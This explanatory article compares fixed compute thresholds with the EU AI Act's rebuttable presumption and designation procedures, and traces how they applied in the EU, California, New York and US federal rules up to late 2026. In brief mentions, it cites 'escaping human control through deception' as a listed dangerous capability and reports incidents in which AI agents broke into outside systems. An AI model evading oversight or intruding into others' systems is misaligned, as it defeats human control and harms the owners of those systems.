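# Rebuttable presumptions and fixed compute thresholds in frontier AI regulation

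## What is a compute trigger, and how does a presumption differ from a fixed line?

A compute trigger is a provision of AI law that attaches duties to a model once its training has used more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Four legal instruments have used one to identify the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set it at 10^26. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) also use 10^26.

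The EU and American thresholds differ in legal effect as well as in size. In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may still argue that the model does not belong in the regulated class. Under the American instruments, a developer whose model passes 10^26 FLOP cannot make that argument, however harmless the model may be.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training a model means running a large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed, by contrast, is the number of operations it performs per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations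 a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 5,300 such chips ten weeks, and 10^26 would take 53,000 chips the same time.

Regulators care about training compute because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's loss (roughly, its error in predicting data) falls as compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails when many people rely on it. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, concede that each of these relationships is imprecise and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

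Their defence is mostly practical, and the main argument is timing. A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data before the run begins, and has to do so anyway because a large run ties up thousands of chips. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, or count its users until it is on the market. The timing matters if a law is meant, for instance, to make the developer guard the model against theft during training.

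The other attraction of a high compute threshold is that the cost of reaching it exempts start-ups and university laboratories without a special clause. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the computing for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and everything except the final large run. The exemption weakens over time, though, since the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling about every two years.

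They add that a cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. They also note that a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods ends up with a weaker model, but might be able to lower a model's benchmark score without reducing its capability.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in the same year. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the thresholds then in place "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that recent progress owed as much to better data and optimisation as to compute. Clean, well-chosen data lets a developer reach the same performance with less training. Models can also improve after the main training run, or by using more computation on each answer once in use. A training threshold does not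 count this additional computation, called inference compute. To show that larger models are not reliably better, she cited cases such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it is based on parameters and the legal thresholds are based on operations. A small model trained for a long time on a great deal of data can use as much compute as a large one trained briefly. It is harder to answer her complaint that no policy adopting 10^25 or 10^26 came with a justification for that figure over a higher or lower one. She warned that too many models would need scrutiny each year if the line were too low, and that it would become "decorative" if it were too high. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator that chooses 10^25 should do so because it has concluded that models like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading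 model of 2023, warrant regulation. Legislators could have given this reason, but Hooker's point was that they had not.

The two papers agree more than their tone suggests, and Heim and Koessler even cite Hooker on the crudeness of the proxy. They differ on the purpose of a trigger. If crossing the line amounts to a finding that the model is dangerous, Hooker's objections are nearly decisive. Heim and Koessler instead want an "initial filter", a quick test of which models deserve a closer look. They compare it to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of carrying out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds some concentration. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, and would rank models on an index of several measures.

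On the filter view, cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise holds that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that requiring only registration does little harm when it catches the wrong model, and that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate AI risks well themselves.

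Since 2024, the evidence has increasingly favoured Hooker's view, but policy advice has moved closer to Heim and Koessler's. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Developers now get a good deal of capability from inference compute and from software that lets a model act as an agent, using tools and carrying out long tasks. Ansari still keeps the thresholds as a pre-screen. So does *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a working group that Governor Newsom asked for advice before the state legislated. It describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and urges lawmakers to provide for changing the number and, if necessary, the metric.

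### Fixed line, presumption and designation

If compute is only a proxy, it matters a lot how firmly the law ties its conclusion to the amount of compute. Legislators can choose among three devices, all familiar outside AI.

A speed limit is a fixed line, also called a bright line. A driver caught at 70 in a 50 zone can dispute the radar reading but little else, and showing that the road was empty and the brakes were new won't help. Similarly, a developer facing a fixed compute trigger can dispute the count of operations but cannot avoid coverage by proving the model safe.

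A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that follows from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. In many places, courts presume that a driver who runs into the car ahead was at fault, but the driver can rebut this by showing that the other car reversed without warning. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities falls into the Act's most heavily regulated class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

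Designation does not require a numerical threshold. With historic buildings, for example, officials examine each building and decide whether to protect it, and the owner has no special duties until they do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

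The practical difference between these devices is the burden of proof, meaning the job of producing evidence and the risk of losing if it is inconclusive. Without a presumption, the Commission would have to show that a model matches the state of the art. With one, the provider has to show that it does not. The Act defines a provider as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the Commission's guidelines with an earlier draft by the law firm Orrick, confirms this reading of the guidelines. Moving the burden might change few outcomes in a field with settled tests, but tests of AI capabilities are often ambiguous, so whoever carries the burden will lose many of the close cases.

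A presumption is also one-sided. A fixed line at 10^26 operations excludes a model at 9 × 10^25 as definitely as it includes one at 1.1 × 10^26. Under the AI Act, a model just below 10^25 is not presumed safe. The Commission can still classify it as posing systemic risk, but has to make the case itself.

### Rules, standards and the cost of deciding

The choice between these devices is a version of an old problem in legal theory, the choice between rules and standards. A *rule* fixes the content of the law in advance ("do not exceed 90 kilometres an hour"), while a *standard* leaves it to be worked out afterwards ("do not drive at an unreasonable speed"). Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two by their costs. Rules typically cost more to create because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use because each person who wants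 to comply has to guess the answer, and each judge has to work it out again.

The balance therefore depends on how often cases arise. In symbols that are not Kaplow's own, let a rule cost *R* to write and *r* to apply to each case, and let a standard cost *S* to write and *s* to apply, with *R* greater than *S* and *s* greater than *r*. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper when

*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, that is, when *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

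Suppose the rule takes 900 more days of work to write, and each case takes 30 fewer days to decide under it. After 30 cases, the time saved equals the extra time spent writing the rule. How much the cases differ also matters. If they are all alike, one answer works for all of them. If they vary, the drafters must either write a longer rule with many branches, which raises *R*, or accept that a short one will give wrong answers.

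By this reasoning, frontier AI looks like a poor subject for rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which applies this literature to AI, observes that only a handful of systems and developers can be at the frontier at any one time, and that the technology changes quickly enough that last year's case may be a bad guide to this year's. Yet all four instruments include a compute threshold. One explanation is that this rule took very little work to write. Kaplow separates when the law gets its content from how detailed that content is, and a compute threshold is about as simple as a rule can be, since it uses one quantity that developers already track for their own budgets. The drafters skipped the harder work of deciding which models are dangerous, which leads to mistakes later when the rule is applied.

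The other explanation is Kaplow's second argument, that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily learn in advance than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted. A company about to commit tens of millions of dollars to a training run has good reason to want to know the requirements first.

A rebuttable presumption combines a rule with a standard. The compute threshold works as a rule for every provider that accepts the classification, and the standard behind it ("capabilities that match or exceed" the leaders) applies only when a provider contests. The Commission therefore has to judge individual models only in disputed cases, and how much work this saves depends on how many providers contest.

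### Two kinds of error and three yardsticks

Any trigger based on a proxy leads to two kinds of error. Over-inclusion means covering models that pose little risk. For example, a developer might use 2 × 10^25 operations to train on badly chosen data, get a mediocre model, and still have the same duties as the developers of leading models. Under-inclusion means missing models that pose substantial risk. For example, a developer might train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and obtain much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the operations.

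No compute threshold can avoid both regulating harmless models and missing dangerous ones, because compute is only loosely linked to risk. Heim and Koessler sorted the possible thresholds of 2024 into three bands. A threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 would have caught models below the frontier of the time, leaving a wide margin of safety but regulating many harmless models. One between 10^25 and 10^26 would have matched the frontier. One above 10^26 would have covered only models more powerful than any then known, with some chance of missing dangerous ones.

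A provider can rebut the presumption if the compute threshold wrongly covers its model, and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold wrongly misses. These remedies work only if the provider thinks the contest is worth the trouble and the Commission notices the model it ought to designate. A fixed line has neither remedy, so its mistakes last until someone amends it. California and New York limit the effects of over-inclusion differently, by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

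A trigger's performance therefore has to be measured on more than accuracy, and three yardsticks cover most of what people argue about.

*Legal certainty* is how early and how confidently a developer can work out for itself whether the trigger applies. Heim and Koessler cite it as their reason for preferring metrics that are easy to measure. They also note that no standard method exists for counting training compute, so even a fixed line does not give perfect certainty.

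*Resistance to evasion* is how hard it is for a developer to deliberately keep a capable model outside the trigger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) covers such manoeuvres and ways to prevent them. Heim and Koessler regard field-wide improvements in training efficiency as natural progress, though critics sometimes treat them as evasion.

General progress belongs under *adaptability*, which means whether a trigger still covers the models its drafters had in mind as training becomes more efficient, cheaper and larger in scale, and how much legal work it takes to correct one that no longer does. The right correction is not always obvious. More efficient training is a reason to lower a threshold, because a given capability then needs fewer operations. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because smaller companies start to cross it, and so is evidence that the models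 already covered are harmless.

These aims conflict. Official discretion helps rules adapt, and it can make evasion pointless if the authority can regulate a model regardless of its compute. But developers can then no longer use their own compute calculations to determine conclusively whether a model is covered.

### The four regimes in December 2026

Only two of the four are in operation. In the EU, the duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the fines at up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for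 information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Under SB 53, which has applied in California since January 2026, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York opened its registration portal in November, ahead of the RAISE Act's start on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the Act's duties. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

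| Regime | Number (operations) | Device | Status, December 2026 | Duties triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption; designation possible below the line | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Safety duties: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Fixed line | Revoked January 2025 | Reporting to the federal government: training plans, security measures, results of adversarial testing |
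| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Fixed line | In effect since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reporting; large frontier developers also publish a safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 | Fixed line | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 72 hours; large frontier developers also register and publish a safety framework |

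## How does the EU decide that a model poses systemic risk?

The 10^25 compute threshold is one step in a longer procedure. A provider first determines whether it has a general-purpose AI model, then whether the model's training compute has passed the threshold or will pass it. If so, the provider must notify the Commission, and can argue at the same time that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. It can also add to the class models that never crossed the threshold, or that crossed it without the provider reporting this.

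The AI Act covers the classification of models as posing systemic risk in two short articles and an annex. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties and has announced that it will follow the guidelines when it does, so a provider that disagrees with them would probably have to persuade a court.

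A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Section 2.1 of the guidelines offers a rough test, which a model passes if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The Commission allows for exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations passes the test but falls outside the rules because it performs only one task. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather fails the test however much compute it uses, because it generates none of these outputs. Since the 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose models, a model that only forecasts the weather could use 3 × 10^25 operations without triggering it.

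### Two routes into the class

The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page of its online edition of the Act, has the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it meets either of these conditions:

- (a) it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators should establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard tests that allow comparison between models);
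- (b) the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII.

Article 51(2) presumes that a model meets condition (a), and only that condition, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Exceeding the threshold is therefore evidence that the model meets condition (a), and a provider that rebuts this evidence avoids classification under that condition.

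The Act distinguishes capability from risk but links them in its definition of systemic risk, which is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on them. The usual reasoning therefore goes from compute to capability and from capability to systemic risk, and a provider can try to challenge either step.

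Condition (a) contains no compute requirement. Taken literally, it means that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations that equals the best in the world already has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must meet the extra duties immediately, without a Commission decision. But nobody could apply the condition without knowing which benchmarks count. Under the Act, the Commission is supposed to specify them in delegated acts, but it had not done so when it issued the guidelines.

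The Commission has dealt with the gap by reading condition (a) narrowly. Under section 2.3.2 of the guidelines, only two things trigger notification until such an act exists. One is crossing 10^25, and the other is modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities so heavily that the modifier becomes a provider too. The Commission goes further in its online answers to questions, where it says it does not expect providers below 10^25 to notify it or comply with the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. This gives smaller developers a clear answer, though on a weaker legal basis than the rest of the scheme. It also leaves designation as the only way to apply those duties to capable models below the threshold.

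### Notification

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the systemic-risk requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met".

Those last words move the deadline forward a great deal, often to a time before the model exists. A developer reserves the chips for a large run well in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use. Recital 112 makes this point. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which help with interpretation but create no duties themselves.) Section 2.3.2 of the guidelines turns the point into steps:

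1. Before starting the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities, the provider estimates the cumulative compute it will use.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider keeps checking its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notifies if the total will cross the line after all.

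A company must notify within two weeks of deciding on training that will pass the threshold, and cannot wait until the count actually passes it. If a company decides on 1 March to begin a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in May, its notification is due by 15 March. If another company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, does not notify, and decides in October to train the same model further, to a total of 1.1 × 10^25, its two weeks run from the October decision.

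The notification has to contain the compute estimate to two significant figures (the guidelines give 2.3 × 10^25 as an example) and a description of how the provider arrived at it.

Early notice lets the AI Office anticipate which models are coming and lets providers start talking to it early, according to recital 112 (reproduced in *Article 52 Procedure*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article). The recital singles out open-source models because it is harder to take the measures that compliance may require once anyone can download the model. Open-source developers also have more to lose from classification. The European Commission exempts many of them from keeping technical documentation for authorities, documenting the model for companies that build on it, and appointing a representative in the EU, but they lose these exemptions if the model has systemic risk.

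### Rebutting the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a provider may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The article does not explain which arguments would qualify. The European Commission's interpretation, in section 2.3.3 of its guidelines, narrows this exception in several ways.

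A provider can contest the classification in two ways. The more natural is to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it. Systemic risk is by definition specific to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose it. The provider can also concede that the model has the capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission leaves this possibility open but does not accept the argument many developers would most want to make, that existing or planned safeguards make the model safe.

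The reasoning for excluding safeguards is sound. Suppose a model can find and exploit software flaws, and its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. The model still has the ability, so somebody has to keep checking that the refusals hold up, as the systemic-risk duties require. If safeguards counted, a provider could escape the duty to maintain them by promising to maintain them. The provider can still use the same safeguards to comply with its duties once the model is in the class. The Commission confirms in its online answers that a model can leave the class if it poses no systemic risk even without safeguards, but section 2.3.3 contains no example of a highly capable model that would qualify. It is hard to think of one, so in practice most contests will probably be about capability.

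To rebut the presumption, the provider has to supply the evidence, and the Commission will ask whether its arguments are "manifestly calling into question this presumption". The word "manifestly" is not in Article 52, but the test resembles the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The word could change the outcome of a close case. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations trails the leading models slightly on most tests and ties with them on one. A neutral judge might find it more likely than not that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but under a "manifestly" test the provider could still lose because the shortfall is not obvious. A provider whose model performs like the leaders of two years earlier should rebut the presumption easily. A provider that lost a close case could tell a court that the Commission had set a higher bar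 than the Act does, but nobody knows yet how the court would respond.

The Commission judges whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" by whether it is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A model that fails to rebut the presumption one year could therefore have succeeded if its provider had notified two years later. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP starts in a better position than one whose model used 9 × 10^25. As the most advanced models improve, providers of models just over the threshold should find it easier to get them out of the systemic-risk class, even if the Commission never uses its power under Article 51(3) to change the threshold.

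The timing of the comparison can also work against a provider that notifies the Commission before a six-month training run, because its future model is compared with the best models of today. If the Commission applies its wording literally, a model that will only match today's best models when it is finished has high-impact capabilities, even though newer models may have overtaken them by then.

As evidence, a provider can submit benchmark results or, before training, forecasts of them based on how performance has scaled with compute. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, size and training data, the tools it is expected to use, and how much text it can process at once.

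This timing is a problem for a developer who spends 2 × 10^25 operations on badly chosen data and gets a mediocre model. When it notified, it presumably expected a good model and had no honest basis for forecasting a bad one. The Act allows arguments "with" the notification, which on a strict reading would exclude the developer's best evidence, because that evidence only exists after training. The European Commission is more lenient. It accepts in its online answers that it may consider new information after the notification, and that its decision may set conditions for re-examining the model if the evidence is uncertain. Without this leniency, the presumption would be nearly impossible to rebut in the over-inclusion cases that most need a remedy.

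### What follows from filing an argument

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider has a right to respond and to see its file, and the final decision must give reasons. Neither Article 52 nor the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets a deadline for this decision. The regulation, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets procedures for model evaluations and fines but not for classification.

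The lack of a deadline matters because filing an argument does not suspend any duties. Suppose a model crosses 10^25 operations on 1 March and the provider has already filed its case. If the Commission rejects the case on 1 September, the provider has owed the systemic-risk duties since 1 March and still owes them. If the Commission accepts it on 1 September, the duties end when the provider is notified, but they still applied for the previous six months. A provider that did nothing during those months would have broken the law, even though it was right about the model.

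This weakens the incentive to contest. The provider has to assess the model's risks, test it and secure it in the meantime, and winning later won't recover what it spent on some of that work, such as evaluation before release. Winning is worth most to a provider that expects to keep the model on the market for years, or to a small company that finds the continuing work a strain. A large developer that has other models in the class, and so already has a safety team and a reporting system, may save little.

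Acceptance is also provisional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example because it has trained the model further, or if the information it gave turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It can also designate the same model later under Annex XIII.

A model that led the field when its provider notified the Commission may be far behind three years later. Article 52(5) gives providers a right to request reassessment only if the Commission designated their models for equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider whose model was classified through the compute threshold would have to rely on the Commission's willingness to consider new information, or on conditions in an earlier decision.

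### Designation

The Act contains two kinds of designation, which the guidelines treat quite differently. One applies when a provider should have notified the Commission and did not. The other applies when the Commission considers a model equivalent to the most advanced ones, whatever its training compute.

| | Designation for failure to notify | Designation for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 52(1) | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) |
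| Models concerned | Models that already meet condition (a), in practice those above 10^25 | Any general-purpose model, including those below 10^25 |
| What the Commission has to establish | That the model met the condition and the provider did not notify | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, using Annex XIII |
| When duties begin | When the model met the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
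| Fine for not notifying | Possible | None, since the provider had no duty to notify |
| Express right to reassessment | No | Yes, from six months after the decision |

The difference in starting dates is fair to developers. A company that hides a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations gains no legal advantage, because its duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission can also fine it. A company whose model reaches the same ability with 9 × 10^24 operations has done nothing wrong, and owes the extra duties only from the day it learns of the Commission's decision. The drawback is that, however dangerous the second model is, nobody has to carry out the systemic-risk work until the Commission has noticed the model, assembled a case and reached a decision.

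Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria that the Commission has to take into account for equivalence:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set;
- (c) the amount of training compute, or a combination of stand-ins for it, such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
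- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- (f) whether it has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight the criteria or set a pass mark. According to *Recital 111*, the decision should rest on an overall assessment of them. The first three criteria mostly describe what went into the model. Criterion (e) comes closest to measuring ability, and the European Commission has indicated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This is probably the Commission's best basis for designating a small model that works well as an agent.

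Under criterion (f), the Commission must presume that a model has high market impact once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption is much weaker than the one at 10^25 because it settles only one criterion and leaves the overall judgement to the Commission.

The Act leaves unclear whether the Commission can designate a model because of its reach alone. Condition (b) covers capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and recital 111 also treats reach as an alternative to capability. On that basis, the Commission could designate a model with modest capabilities that thousands of European companies have built into their products. The provider could object that the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which its model lacks. Both readings have support in the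 text, and the issue will probably stay open until the Commission designates such a model and the provider sues.

A provider that wants its designation lifted must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

### Practice since August 2025

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. From 2 August 2025, providers had to notify it of models above the threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, worked mainly through what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as the Commission's first tool of choice, and reports that most of the relevant providers had signed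 the code of practice on how to meet the duties. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in March that, according to an AI Office official, some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of their training data.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require a provider to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict or recall a model. Under the procedural rules of July 2026, access can extend to the model's weights and to everything the provider's own employees can see, and the Commission may require logging to be switched off so that the provider cannot track the tests.

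The AI Office used the first of these powers on 24 August, in letters titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that providers with systemic-risk models received further questions about their extra safety duties under Article 55. The office must therefore have had a working view of which providers had such models. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, but the Commission did not publish the full list.

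Since then, enforcement has focused on what models do more than on how they are classified. After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the incidents, including how many had happened and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

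*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from the same month, signed by three civil-society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures. Their complaint fits the classification procedure well, because the Commission learns that a model has crossed 10^25 from its provider's report and can designate an unreported model only if it finds out some other way.

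Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no official public list and no official count of notifications. Product names are a poor guide to which models are covered, because the Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. A release marketed as new may legally be an old model, still within the transition period for models from before August 2025. The Commission concedes that telling the difference may require non-public technical details.

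It is also unclear whether the Commission has accepted a rebuttal or designated any model. Its public statements about enforcement have covered dialogues, information requests and incidents. Few providers may have contested their classification, since the companies with the most advanced models could hardly argue that their models lag behind, and the others would have to meet the obligations while they waited for a decision. Without a published decision, providers have no worked example of what "manifestly" requires or of how the Commission weighs the Annex XIII criteria. People outside the Commission also cannot tell, without the list, whether a model left the class after a successful rebuttal or its provider never notified the Commission.

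## How do the American triggers work, and how fixed are they?

The American triggers are simpler than the EU's because they allow neither rebuttal nor designation. Executive Order 14110 and the early drafts of SB 53 let officials change the test without new legislation, but under the final state laws only legislators can change it.

### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce rule

The order directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing *dual-use foundation models*, which it defined mainly by what they could do. According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2024), these were models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such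 tasks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model, and the European Commission later took the same position.

The order used numerical thresholds for its reporting duty because the government wanted to know about training runs before the models existed. A company had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second also had to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

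These figures applied only until the department set its own technical conditions, which it then had to update as the technology changed.

The department began on 26 January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it by email every quarter of any covered training run or cluster under way or planned for the next six months. For example, a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations for August would have had to give notice by 15 April. The department would then have sent it questions, to be answered within 30 days, about how it protected the training process, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and what its adversarial tests had found. The company would then have had to file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that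 it had nothing new to report.

The department kept the 10^26 threshold in the proposed rule and left biological models to a separate survey. It also proposed raising the minimum connection speed between machines in a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the order's condition that all the machines be in one data centre.

The proposed rule came closer to a pure compute threshold than the order did. In its explanation, the department described the trigger as a training run for a dual-use foundation model, but the proposed regulatory text applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. Under that wording, a company training a weather model above the threshold would have had to notify the department, and the model's lack of dangerous abilities would have mattered only when the company answered the department's questions.

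Few companies would have had to report at first. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that 10^26 was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use.

The department's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information needed for national defence. Critics such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the government should not use an emergency statute in this way. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought this was a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one, since Congress had widened "national defense" to include things like critical infrastructure. He also pointed out that the leading developers had not opposed mandatory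 reporting in their comments. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on what the department could collect and how it could use the information.

The Act is broad enough that the department could probably also have sent questions to companies below the threshold. But neither the order nor the proposed rule included a procedure for bringing such companies into the regular reporting system.

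Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration dropped it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal. This was the easiest American trigger to update or abolish, because the executive branch could do either without Congress.

### SB 53

California's legislators had already tried to use a compute threshold in 2024, with SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and a new Board of Frontier Models could have changed its scope by regulation. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk and be able to shut a dangerous model down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Governor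 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

That objection applies equally to SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and which Newsom signed in September 2025. But a misplaced threshold matters less under SB 53, because the law requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk without setting a safety standard or banning the release of any model.

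The final law has one threshold for models and another for companies. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed to produce general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

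Every frontier developer must publish basic facts when it releases a frontier model, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments at each release, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

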